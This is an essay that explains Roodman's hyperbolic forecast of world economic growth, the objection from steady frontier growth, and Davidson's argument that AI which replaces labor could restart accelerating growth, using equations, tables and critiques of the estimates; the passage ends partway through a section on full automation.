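# The "standard story" objection to Roodman's explosive-growth forecast, and Davidson's reply

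## Two records of economic growth and two forecasts

Economic growth is the rise in the value of the goods and services that people produce. Economists measure a year's production, adjusted for inflation, as gross domestic product (GDP) for a single country and gross world product (GWP) for the whole world. Dividing either by population gives output per person, which is also a rough measure of average income.

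Output per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, and the only real break in the trend was the Great Depression. Over a longer span, growth in world output has accelerated. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, pieced together a series for gross world product (GWP) that starts in 10,000 BCE. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that annual growth in this series first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extending the American record gives a forecast of 2 or 3% annual growth in 2100, while extending the world record gives 30% within a few decades.

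The two records measure different things. The American record is a proxy for frontier growth, which is growth of output per person in the most technologically advanced economies. GWP growth combines frontier growth with population growth and with catch-up growth in poorer countries as they adopt existing technology. GWP can therefore accelerate while the frontier advances steadily, but not for long, because catch-up growth ends once poorer countries reach the frontier.

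The records also differ in shape. A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year grows exponentially and always takes the same time to double. When the percentage rises, growth is super-exponential and each doubling takes less time than the last. At 0.03% a year, output doubles in about 2,300 years, at 3% in about 23 years, and at 30% in under three.

### Roodman's case for acceleration

Roodman and Davidson both wrote as researchers at Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Roodman's case rests mainly on a property of ideas that the economist Paul Romer built into growth theory in 1990: they are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use one idea at once. Two farmers can use the same method of crop rotation at the same time, but not the same ox. An economy that duplicates all its workers and machines should therefore produce twice as much without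 needing a second set of ideas. If its ideas also improve, output more than doubles.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's (2020) plain-language companion to the paper, uses an example to show how this produces acceleration. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. The extra labor, capital and skills double output, and the better technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with a fourfold increase the generation before.

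For most of history the loop ran through population: more ideas brought more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. (In rich countries extra output stopped bringing extra people in the late nineteenth century, which matters a great deal to Davidson's reply.)

Roodman also argues that theory explains the long acceleration more easily than the two centuries of steady growth at the frontier. In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, growth settles at a constant rate only because the modeler assumes that labor and technology grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. When output can affect every input, as it surely does over millennia, the model almost never produces steady growth. This is a fair point about theory, but the steady growth still happened, even if economists have trouble deriving it.

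### From a growth law to a date

The simplest law with this property makes the growth of output Y depend on its own level:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Here a is a constant that sets the pace, and B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. Dividing both sides by Y gives a percentage growth rate of aY^B. If B is zero, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is positive, a bigger economy grows faster. Starting from output Y₀ at time zero, the solution is

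Y(t) = (Y₀^(−B) − aBt)^(−1/B)

When B is positive, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time Y₀^(−B)/(aB). Because the exponent outside the bracket is negative, output goes to infinity at that moment. This is called hyperbolic growth.

Adding up the doubling times gives the same result. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes only about 68% as long as the one before. Because the doubling times keep shrinking by this ratio, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, a little over three times as long as the first doubling.

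The physicist and cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 1960, when they fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population soon stopped following the curve. Its growth rate peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year and had halved by 2020.

### Data and randomness

Roodman's series uses standard but rough sources. Population figures before 1900 come largely from the historical atlas of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and income per person comes from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates go back to the year 1. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumes 4 million people living at subsistence, on $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, for a GWP of $1.6 billion. The 2019 figure is $73.6 trillion. In fitting his model, he gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight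 of modern ones and leaves out everything before 10,000 BCE, partly because ideas could not spread in the modern way until people had language.

On a graph with logarithmic scales for both output and the years remaining until 2047, these points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. Extending the line gives a GWP of $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later.

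Earlier authors had fitted similar curves. What Roodman adds is a coherent treatment of chance:

dY = (aY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σY^(1+B/2)dW

The term δY allows for a constant rate of decay (or growth), and the last term adds a random shock at every instant, scaled by σ. A shock such as a plague or a lucky invention changes output, which affects all later growth, so the same parameters can produce many different histories. In one of the twenty that Roodman simulated from 10,000 BCE, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not done so by 5000 CE.

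With the random version of the model, Roodman can attach margins of error to his estimates and measure how unusual the actual course of history was. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which is a good fit, though growth in recent decades has been slower than the model implies. Roodman also hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, yet the model puts the probability that output never explodes, starting from 2019 GWP, at about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the model's form is correct, and it is so small mostly because the model leaves out uncertainty about that form.

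### The forecast dates

In Roodman's model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Growth must pass any finite threshold before then. Davidson reports that the model's median for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

These dates are surprisingly stable, considering how little anyone knows about output in 5000 BCE. Roodman took published error margins, which run from 1% for the year 2000 to 100% for 10,000 BCE, and shifted every observation down and then up by an amount that reflected its margin. The median year of infinite output moved to 2050 in one case and 2043 in the other. Switching to a GWP series by the economist Brad De Long moved the median by nine years, and the choice of which years to include moved it further. Davidson writes that the median moved by less than five years in all of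 Roodman's checks, including those with different data sets, which is true for the error margins but too strong as a general claim.

| Data used in the fit | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Preferred, shifted down by error margins | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, shifted up by error margins | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
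| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, but ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

One of these dates has already passed. The preferred series includes nineteen more years of ordinary growth than its shortened version, and its median date is sixteen years later.

Shifting the data within their error margins is a limited test, because it moves all the ancient figures in the same direction and so preserves the general pattern of acceleration. Davidson grants that the true growth rate may have been roughly flat from 5000 BCE to 1600. A flat rate would hardly change the forecast dates, because growth was certainly much slower in the distant past than it is now, but it would remove much of the reason to believe in a smooth law of acceleration.

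The choice of variable also matters. The model puts the median explosion in 2175 when fitted to world population alone. It breaks down when fitted to world income per person, with the median simulated history exploding by 6600 BCE. Roodman had warned that the model suits total output better, since a society reinvests its total output, not its output per head. Even so, the case for an explosion around the middle of this century depends heavily on GWP being the right variable to extrapolate.

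### What Roodman makes of infinity

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite in 2047 or in any other year. The paper presents its forecast as an "outside view", a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for a prediction based on how similar things have gone before rather than on the details of the case. Roodman uses it to question the usual expectation of steady growth, not to replace it.

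On this reading, an infinity means that the model is being applied outside the conditions in which it works, where factors it leaves out begin to matter. New ideas take time to spread, for instance, but in the equations they spread instantly. Allowing for this delay removes the literal infinity, but output could still become enormous, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for that to happen.

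Natural resources are a more serious omission. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity depletes and that renews slowly. Output took off as before, then the resources collapsed and output fell to zero. The scenario is deliberately crude, and nobody in it changes course as the damage mounts. But it shows that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without implying that the acceleration continues forever. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly regular growth suggest, and that it could shoot upward, crash, or do one after the other.

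### Davidson's question and the three stories

Davidson's report, published in June 2021, was written to help Open Philanthropy decide how much of its money should go to reducing risks from advanced AI. To decide this, Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far away "transformative AI" might be. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined this, in a draft report, as AI that drives GWP growth to roughly 20–30% a year, and had put its probability at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. These are high probabilities for an extraordinary event. Growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would by definition rule out transformative AI this century, so Davidson examined whether economics gives strong reasons to expect such growth. He concluded that it does not, though this does not show that transformative AI is likely.

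The report defines "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, and sorts forecasts into three "stories". In the standard story, growth up to 2100 resembles that of the last century or slows down. Davidson also includes a modest rise here, to 4% a year for example. In the explosive growth story, which includes Roodman's extrapolation, the acceleration of the last 10,000 years continues and leads to explosive growth by 2100. According to the ignorance story, nobody understands either trend well enough to trust it, and nobody should rule out another large increase in growth, since growth has risen greatly before.

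Based on the two trends alone, Davidson starts close to the ignorance story. The standard story deserves more weight for the near future because its data are recent and reliable. The explosive growth story gains weight over longer horizons because it draws on a longer record.

Roodman's model extrapolates dates for explosive growth from past output alone, with no term for AI. Davidson argues instead that AI could set off explosive growth if it can replace human labor across most of the economy. His argument gives no date without a separate forecast of when such AI will arrive. Slow growth today is therefore direct evidence against Roodman's dates, but it bears only indirectly on Davidson's claim.

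Davidson sometimes describes the record of steady growth as 120 years long and sometimes as 150. Both periods end around 2020, but the longer one begins in 1870 and the shorter one around 1900. US income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870. Davidson compared figures for the United States, England and France by eye and found that growth speeds up in series that begin in 1700 or 1800, but hardly at all in series that begin around 1900.

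## What 120 years of steady growth says against Roodman's forecast

In Roodman's model, a bigger economy grows faster. The world economy is many times larger than it was in 1900, so growth rates should have risen a great deal since then. In the richest countries, they have hardly risen. The forecast conflicts only mildly with the record of world output, but much more with the record of these frontier economies.

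### World output since 1970

Roodman tested the model on each observation using only earlier data. For 2000, for example, he fitted the model to the observations up to 1990, calculated the range of outcomes it implied for 2000, and checked where the actual figure fell in that range. World output in 1980 fell between the 40th and 50th percentiles. In 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 it fell between the 20th and 30th, which is low but not remarkable for any single year.

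Four low results in a row are harder to explain. The model treats shocks in different periods as independent, so the probability of four successive results below the 30th percentile is 0.3^4, or less than 1%. A run noticed only afterwards is somewhat weaker evidence than this suggests, since long series often contain one. But there was also an earlier run of high results, with output above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913. Davidson infers that whatever makes growth fast or slow in one period tends to carry over into the next. Allowing for this makes the recent figures less improbable, but it also delays the explosion, because slow growth should then persist for a while. Roodman's model instead has growth rebound at once, with a median rate of about 7% for 2020, when world output had recently been growing at 3 to 3.5% a year.

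Growth has stopped accelerating before and later sped up again. Between 200 BCE and 1000 CE it was slower than in the previous thousand years, and world output rose only 1.7-fold. Between 1200 and 1400 output did not rise at all. From 1970 to 2020 growth again failed to accelerate, but output rose 5.4-fold. This pause is shorter than the earlier ones, but the rise in output matters more than the number of years because output drives growth in Roodman's model. At his estimate of B, that rise should have multiplied the growth rate by about 2.5.

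### The frontier is the harder case

World figures understate the problem for Roodman's forecast, because catch-up growth in poorer countries hides the lack of acceleration in rich ones. At the economic frontier, growth has not accelerated for about 120 years. Davidson estimates that output rose 10- to 15-fold in that time, but his range mixes total English output, which rose about tenfold between 1900 and 2016, with US income per person, which rose about 14-fold between 1870 and 2016. At 1.8% a year, US income per person would have risen eight- or ninefold since 1900.

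Davidson concludes that the frontier departs from the accelerating trend by two to three times as much as GWP does. That is true in years and in raw multiples, but in Roodman's law growth speeds up with each doubling of output. GWP's 5.4-fold rise is about 2.4 doublings and the frontier's 10- to 15-fold rise is 3.3 to 3.9, so the frontier's departure measured in doublings is about one and a half times as large. That is still a serious miss, because if the law held at the frontier, growth there should have risen from about 2% a year to 7% or more.

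Roodman could answer that he built the model for the whole world, and that a model of one country leaves out research done elsewhere. But the model's mechanism ought to work in rich countries too, because they invest mainly in their own growth and a larger economy can pay for more research. Davidson thinks the simplest reading of the model is that frontier growth and catch-up growth should both accelerate.

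French data provide a rough test. When Roodman fitted the model to French income per person, every observation after 1870 fell below the model's median, mostly between the 20th and 35th percentiles. The model suits income per person less well than total output, so this is weaker evidence than the same result for GWP would be. But France was sometimes behind the frontier, and catching up should have made its growth faster.

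Frontier growth also stayed at 2% despite several changes that should have raised it. Roodman's model assumes that societies invest a constant share of output, yet rich countries have spent a rising share on research. Countries such as Japan joined the frontier, education improved, and women and people of color entered professions that had largely excluded them. Davidson cites an estimate by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues that better use of talent explains 20 to 40% of the growth in US output per person over about 60 years. Gains like these cannot continue forever. Without them, frontier growth would have been slower, and even with them, US growth has slowed since 2000.

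### What experts expect

Economists who forecast growth to 2100 mostly extrapolate from past growth in frontier economies. Davidson relies on a 2018 survey by Peter Christensen and colleagues, who asked experts for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts for average annual growth in world output per person up to 2100. The combined answers fit a normal distribution with a mean of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. No expert's 90th percentile was above 6%.

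Davidson has three reservations about the survey:

- The experts did not specialize in forecasts of this kind, and on average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.
- The survey gave them growth data for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent US growth, but no information about the longer acceleration or about mechanisms, such as advanced AI, that might restart it.
- It did not ask about explosive growth, and the experts had no chance to comment on outcomes they thought less than 10% likely.

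The survey also asked about average growth, which can be modest even if growth becomes explosive late in the period. Seventy years of growth at 2% followed by ten at 30% average only about 5% a year. That is still well above the combined forecast's 90th percentile of about 3.5%.

Davidson still considers the survey the most compelling evidence for the standard story against explosive growth, because experts can imagine a break in the trend, while the formal models he reviewed cannot represent one. Those models use data from after 1900, and most of them, like Solow and Swan's, assume constant progress in technology at the frontier. Davidson did not know how much the experts had relied on such models. If they based their answers on them, the survey adds little independent evidence.

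### Which record should be the default?

One economist who reviewed the report objected that the null hypothesis (the assumption to keep until evidence overturns it) should be that world growth continues at 1 to 4% a year, and that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who predicts an explosion. The reviewer gave the example of a daughter who tripled in weight in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed little more than 100. The biology of growth is a better guide than extrapolation, even though it depends on finely balanced hormone levels. Similarly, the reviewer argued, existing theories of economic growth have plausible mechanisms and rarely produce explosions, whereas the long-run extrapolation has no theory behind it.

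Davidson replied that he had meant to set two possible defaults side by side, and he edited the report's abstract to make this clearer. The reviewer agreed that nobody can dismiss explosive growth merely because it has never happened, since someone in 1750 could have dismissed modern growth for the same reason.

The analogy works against blind extrapolation, but it is unfair to Roodman, whose curve has a theory behind it. People also know when children stop growing because they have seen it many times, and they have no such record for world economies. A better reason to treat steady growth as the default, at least for the next decade or two, is that the past 120 years of frontier growth took place in conditions much closer to today's than those of 5000 BCE.

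In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones, an economist who also reviewed the report, accepts that growth accelerated. If incomes had always grown at the modern rate, people in earlier centuries would have been too poor to survive. He objects to another step, Davidson's argument that because growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it could rise tenfold again, to 30%. Jones replies that this ratio depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows. If growth began at 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it began at zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case, the increase is about 3 percentage points. History therefore shows that growth can rise by 3 points but provides no precedent for a jump of nearly 30.

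Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive and said he would lean on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600, after growth had risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. One thinks another tenfold rise is possible. The other, who turns out to be wrong, says that history shows a rise of only about 0.3 percentage points and that 3% growth would be crazy. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of world output, so that nobody can inflate the ratio by picking an arbitrarily low starting point. This rule would exclude the near-zero growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when output rose by only about a quarter in Roodman's data.

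The example from 1600 relies on hindsight. An economist in 1900 could have used the same argument to say that 30% growth was possible in the twentieth century, but growth came nowhere near that. A tenfold rise in the growth rate by 2100 would also be the fastest so far, since the last one took centuries and the one before it about 6,000 years. Davidson uses the precedent only to answer people who call 30% growth impossible. It is a fair answer to them, but it does not make such growth likely.

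Jones also pointed out that if income per person grew 30% a year for 25 years, it would rise about 700-fold (Jones rounds this to 1,000), while US income today is only about 100 times the survival level. Davidson replied that much of humanity's past progress went into supporting a larger population rather than raising incomes, and that ten years of 30% growth would involve about as much progress as the last hundred years. Jones accepted the point about population and said that such growth seemed more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than for a sustained one. This narrows the disagreement, because Davidson's own probability estimate requires only a little over ten years of such growth.

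### Spurts and steps

A defender of Roodman's curve could argue that growth at the frontier comes in spurts. Some discoveries open the way to many others, and then progress slows until the next one. World output could still follow a smooth curve if catch-up growth filled the gaps between spurts. Davidson thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if catch-up growth offset the frontier's unevenness almost exactly. He also thinks this defense undermines Roodman's dates, because the next spurt might be a long way off or might never come.

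More radically, growth may never have followed a smooth curve. Ben Garfinkel, another of the report's reviewers, suggests that the growth rate rose in a single slow step between about 1500 and 1900. The economist Robin Hanson describes several steps, each leading to a new steady rate, including one with farming around 10,000 BCE and another with industry around 1700.

The ancient data are too poor to settle the matter, but Davidson fitted Roodman's model separately to the data from before 1600 and from after 1800. The earlier data give B = 0.18 and a median date of 2951 for explosive growth. The later data give B = 0.03, close to plain exponential growth, and a median of 2213. Davidson takes this as a sign that growth was speeding up both before and after the industrial revolution. He may be right, but both estimates of B are far below the 0.55 for the full series, so most of the measured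 acceleration seems to come from the change between the two periods, as it would if growth had risen in a step.

The best evidence for a continuous process comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as they had by initial population, as we would expect if more people produce more ideas. There are 120 ways to order five regions, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But it could have another cause, such as the better plants and animals for farming that Eurasia seems to have started with. Davidson concludes that increasing returns were probably important to long-run growth but do not fully explain it.

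Growth in steps does not rule out explosive growth either. Anyone who argues that it does has to explain why growth stepped up before but never will again. Hanson tentatively expects the next step by 2100, with world output then doubling every two weeks or less. But two steps in 12,000 years are too few to reveal a pattern. If steps arrived at random at that rate, the chance of one in any given 80 years would be a little over 1%. Giving a step this century a high probability requires either assuming that steps are becoming more frequent or having a particular cause in mind.

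### Starting the forecast from today's growth

Davidson also tried to repair Roodman's forecast. In Roodman's model, future growth rises because the economy is getting bigger and because recent growth was below the model's trend and should return to it. The second reason produces the 7% figure for 2020. Davidson's "growth-differences" model, which he also calls the "growth multiplier" model, keeps only the first, so it starts from the current growth rate.

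The model divides history into periods in which world output grew by a fixed factor. If that factor is two, the last two periods run from 1977 to 2000 and from 2000 to 2019. The growth rate in the second was 1.19 times the rate in the first, a ratio called the growth multiplier. To forecast the next period, the model picks one of the historical multipliers at random and applies it to the current growth rate. For example, if the rate is 4% and the multiplier is 1.25, the rate becomes 5% and output doubles again in about 14 years. The model then picks another multiplier for the following period, and so on. In the past, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled, so most simulated futures still end in explosive growth.

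Davidson prefers periods in which output grew by a factor of 1.6. The median date for explosive growth is then 2082, about 40 years later than in Roodman's model, and the 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870. He also tried giving older observations less weight, so that one from 1820 counts about half as much as one from 2000. This moves the median to between 2090 and 2093, with about a 15% chance that explosive growth never comes. If the observation from 1820 counts only a quarter as much, the median is 2130, but Davidson considers that discount too steep for a long-range forecast because the last 50 years then dominate the result.

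He also refitted both models without the oldest data. The figures for his own model include the lower weights for older observations.

| Earliest data used | Median date of explosive growth, Roodman's model | Median date, growth-differences model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 2000 BCE | 2046 | 2090 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
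| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Both medians fall before 2100 when the data start in 1300 or earlier, and after 2100 when the data start in 1600. The forecasts from data starting in 1300, 1600 and 1800 are rough, because Roodman's model fits those series poorly. The median forecast therefore puts an explosion in this century only if the slow growth of the Middle Ages belongs to the same process as growth today, which believers in a step deny.

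The growth-differences model deals well with the unrealistic starting growth rate in Roodman's forecast. But it does not answer the objection based on steady growth at the frontier, because it uses only world output and takes its multipliers from a history in which growth usually rose. It therefore assumes that the old process is still running. The sample is also small, because world output has doubled only about 15 times since 5000 BCE. Davidson does not take the exact numbers seriously. The model is more useful for its broader result, which is that starting the forecast from actual growth makes the median date decades later and the range of plausible dates enormous.

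### Ignorance or steady growth?

Davidson argues that this evidence should move people away from the explosive growth story and toward the ignorance story, but should not make them confident in steady growth, because the failure of one model does not show that another is right.

He is right that the frontier record does not justify certainty. A trend that has lasted 120 years can end within the next 80, particularly when growth was so different in the centuries before it. But besides discrediting Roodman's dates, the record is direct evidence that something keeps frontier growth steady, so it should raise the probability that growth stays steady, even if nobody knows the cause. Since the future is uncertain, growth could also stagnate or rise to 5% or 10%, so uncertainty by itself is not a reason to give much weight to 30%.

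Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at about 2% if AI that can replace human workers does not arrive in time, though he considers 5 to 10% reasonable. His figure is low because he mostly trusts theories in which growth accelerates only when the number of people, or of something that can do their work, also accelerates. Someone who distrusts those theories could choose a higher figure. Nearly all of the probability Davidson gives to explosive growth comes from his argument about AI, and very little from the long-run trend alone.

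## How AI that replaces labor could restart acceleration

Davidson argues that growth at the frontier stopped accelerating because the loop from output to people to ideas broke in rich countries. AI that can do human work would restore the loop in a new form, because a society can use its output to build more AI.

### Why acceleration stopped

An input to production is accumulable if more output leads to more of that input. Capital is accumulable because a richer society can build more machines. When food was scarce, labor was accumulable too, since a bigger harvest could feed more people. Technology also grew with output, because more people had more ideas. Roodman's explanation of the long acceleration relies on all three inputs growing with output.

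From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children even though their incomes were rising, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer and better educated but no longer more numerous, so labor stopped being accumulable. Capital and technology still were, but Davidson argues that they could not sustain acceleration on their own. He writes in his abstract that these two inputs alone did not have increasing returns, which is not quite right. If output rises with capital to the power of 0.4, the figure he uses, doubling both inputs multiplies output by about 2.6. In his detailed argument, he claims that such returns were too weak to offset the growing difficulty of research.

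The dates fit this account fairly well. Frontier growth leveled off about 20 years after fertility began to fall. World output growth stopped accelerating at about the time population growth peaked.

### Why growth then held steady

Population kept growing after 1880, and if more people have more ideas, growth might have been expected to keep speeding up. Semi-endogenous growth models explain why it did not. In these models, technology A improves according to

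dA/dt = δL^λ A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way. The research-returns parameter φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Dividing by A gives technology's percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^(1−φ). When φ is below 1, better technology makes the next 1% improvement harder, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. A steady rate requires a research force that keeps growing. If the research force grows at rate n, technology settles at a growth rate of λn/(1−φ).

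Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at −2.1 from about 80 years of American data, assuming that λ is 1. With φ rounded to −2, technology grows a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year, so adding people kept growth going without speeding it up.

Davidson is about 75% confident that exponential population growth is the ultimate cause of steady income growth. He prefers this explanation mainly because most rival models produce steady growth only if a parameter has one exact value. Some, for example, need φ to be exactly 1. New knowledge makes research easier, but researchers also use up the easy discoveries, and there is no obvious reason for the two effects to combine to give exactly that value. Solow compared relying on such luck in one of these models to believing in the tooth fairy. The semi-endogenous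 models Davidson favors assume only that the number of researchers grew at a roughly constant rate, which it did.

Davidson treats one weakness here too lightly. He cites work by John Fernald and Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones, the reviewer) that attributes 58% of US growth since 1950 to the rising share of people in research and 20% to better education. That leaves at most about a fifth for population growth. If so, steady growth was also rather lucky, because it depended on several temporary gains adding up to about 2% a year.

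The best alternative Davidson found is a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, in which market forces keep growth steady. Investment in technology would otherwise cause explosive growth, but new firms keep entering and spread that investment more thinly. Davidson doubts the model because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. He still considers steady growth slightly more likely because of the model.

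If the semi-endogenous account is right, growth should slow this century. The United Nations projects much slower population growth, and the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. Davidson cites a projection by Peter Kruse-Andersen that income per person will grow by an average of only 0.45% a year to 2100. Davidson therefore gives a probability of about 65% to a slowdown if sufficiently capable AI does not arrive. This is a version of the standard story in which growth slows instead of continuing at 2% a year.

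### Making labor accumulable again

Davidson imagines robots that can do every human job at lower cost. Total labor is then the number of human workers plus the number of robots, and a society can increase it by investing output in more robots. More ideas bring more output, more output brings more robots, and more robots bring more ideas. The growth of robot labor also isn't limited by the time it takes to raise a child, which limited how fast labor could grow even before the demographic transition.

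Whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Davidson works this out in a simplified version of Roodman's model:

Y = AK^α L^β W^(1−α−β)

Here K is capital, L is labor and W is a fixed supply of land. The exponents α and β measure how strongly output responds to capital and labor. Society invests constant shares of output in capital, labor and research, and research raises technology at a rate proportional to A^(φ_A) Y. Growth accelerates if

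α + β > −φ_A/(1−φ_A)

Davidson points out in a note that φ_A differs from the φ in semi-endogenous models, because the input to research in this model is output rather than researchers. Bloom and colleagues' data give about −2.1 for φ and about −3 for φ_A.

The condition compares two effects of a doubling of technology. Research becomes harder, so output must rise by a factor of 2^(1−φ_A) to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. Better technology also raises output, which pays for more capital and labor, which raise output again. Ignoring depreciation, output rises by a total factor of 2^(1/(1−α−β)). Growth accelerates if this second factor is larger than 2^(1−φ_A). When labor cannot be accumulated, β drops out of the second factor, leaving only capital's exponent, α.

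| Accumulable alongside technology | φ_A | Rise in output when technology doubles | Rise needed for constant technology growth | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labor (α + β = 0.9) | −3 | 1,024-fold | 16-fold | Accelerates |
| Capital and labor (α + β = 0.9) | −9 | 1,024-fold | 1,024-fold | At the threshold |
| Capital only (α = 0.4) | 0.2 | 3.2-fold | 1.7-fold | Accelerates |
| Capital only (α = 0.4) | −0.67 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | At the threshold |
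| Capital only (α = 0.4) | −1.3 | 3.2-fold | 4.9-fold | Exponential |
| Capital only (α = 0.4) | −3 | 3.2-fold | 16-fold | Exponential |

If labor can be accumulated, growth accelerates for any φ_A above −9, and the modern estimate of −3 is well above that. If it can't, and the workforce grows at a constant rate, growth stays exponential for any φ_A below −0.67, which includes −3. On these numbers, the demographic transition would have ended acceleration, and robots would restart it.

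### Did research simply get harder?

The value of 0.2 in the table is Roodman's own estimate, fitted to data going back to 10,000 BCE. If it still held, capital and technology would have been enough to keep growth accelerating after the demographic transition. Davidson therefore has to reject the estimate for modern times.

Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that the value is so high today. Frontier growth has not accelerated for 120 years, which is strong evidence against it. The estimate may also include one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research and business. When he restricts the data to the years since 1000 CE, Roodman's method gives −1.3, which is low enough for exponential growth.

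This is reasonable, but the first reason explains the slowdown with a parameter that was chosen using the slowdown. The data on research productivity provide better support because they measure the difficulty of research more directly. In his reply to the standard story, Davidson therefore keeps Roodman's mechanism but not his dates. The mechanism operates only when labor can be accumulated, and a curve fitted to past output cannot show when AI will make that possible.

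The change in the estimate also suggests that acceleration may instead have ended because research became harder. Charles Jones found that a φ of 0.5 fits the last 10,000 years, while Bloom and colleagues found −2.1 for recent decades. Davidson replies that in Jones's model and a similar one by Kremer, growth accelerates when labor is accumulable and is exponential when it is not, whichever of these values φ takes.

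Davidson says these models accelerate "comfortably" even at the lower value, but the margin is narrow. They accelerate only if land's exponent is less than about a third, which is Kremer's high-end estimate. In Roodman's model, the demographic transition could not have ended acceleration with φ_A at 0.2, so harder research and the loss of accumulable labor must both have contributed.

Davidson accepts that it remains uncertain why growth stopped accelerating, but his argument about AI does not depend much on the answer. Even if acceleration ended because research became harder, accumulable labor would still restart it in Roodman's simplified model, because the calculation already uses the pessimistic modern estimate.

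### AI as a kind of capital

The same conclusion follows from models that economists built to study modern growth. In these models AI is a form of capital. Today extra capital runs into diminishing returns because people have to use it. A country can give every worker a better laptop, but giving each worker a tenth laptop would add almost nothing. AI that replaced both the laptop and its user would remove this limit.

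How far it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital replaces labor. A common assumption is that σ equals 1, which gives the Cobb-Douglas form used above. Davidson takes a model of this kind from Philippe Aghion and colleagues and adds land. Capital helps to produce both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates if

β/(1−α) > 1−φ

In this condition, α is capital's exponent in producing goods and β is capital's exponent in research. Earlier, β was labor's exponent. When φ is −2, the left side of the condition must exceed 3.

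In a competitive economy, capital's exponent equals its share of income, which is about 40%. If the share is the same in research, the left side is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, far below 3. It would exceed 3 if capital's share rose above 75% in both activities. Davidson thinks this is unlikely in the next couple of decades but could happen by 2100. But by his figures, the share had risen by only 5% in 20 years. Even if that means five percentage points, reaching 75% at the same pace would take about 140 years. To pass the threshold this century, the share would have to rise much faster than it has recently, for example through rapid automation.

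When σ is above 1, capital can replace any amount of labor, though this may take a lot of capital. Capital's share of income then rises toward the combined share that labor and capital used to earn. α now stands for the combined returns to capital and labor in production, and β for the combined returns in research. The table sets both at 0.9, leaving 0.1 for land, and keeps φ at −2.

| Where σ is above 1 | Condition for lasting acceleration | Result |
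|---|---|---|
| Neither activity | φ > 1 | Not met |
| Production only | α ≥ 1, or φ > 1 | Not met |
| Research only | β > 1−φ | Not met: 0.9 is below 3 |
| Both | β/(1−α) > 1−φ | Met: 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is above 3 |

Davidson writes the assumption in the last row as "α + β = 0.9", apparently by mistake, since the answer of 9 requires α and β to each be 0.9. The result would hold as long as land and other fixed inputs accounted for less than a quarter of each activity. But it requires AI to replace labor in both research and production. Davidson expects automated research to lead to automated production, because finding ways to automate tasks is a research problem.

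### Full automation

If AI does all the work and land imposes no limit, production becomes very simple:

Y = AK

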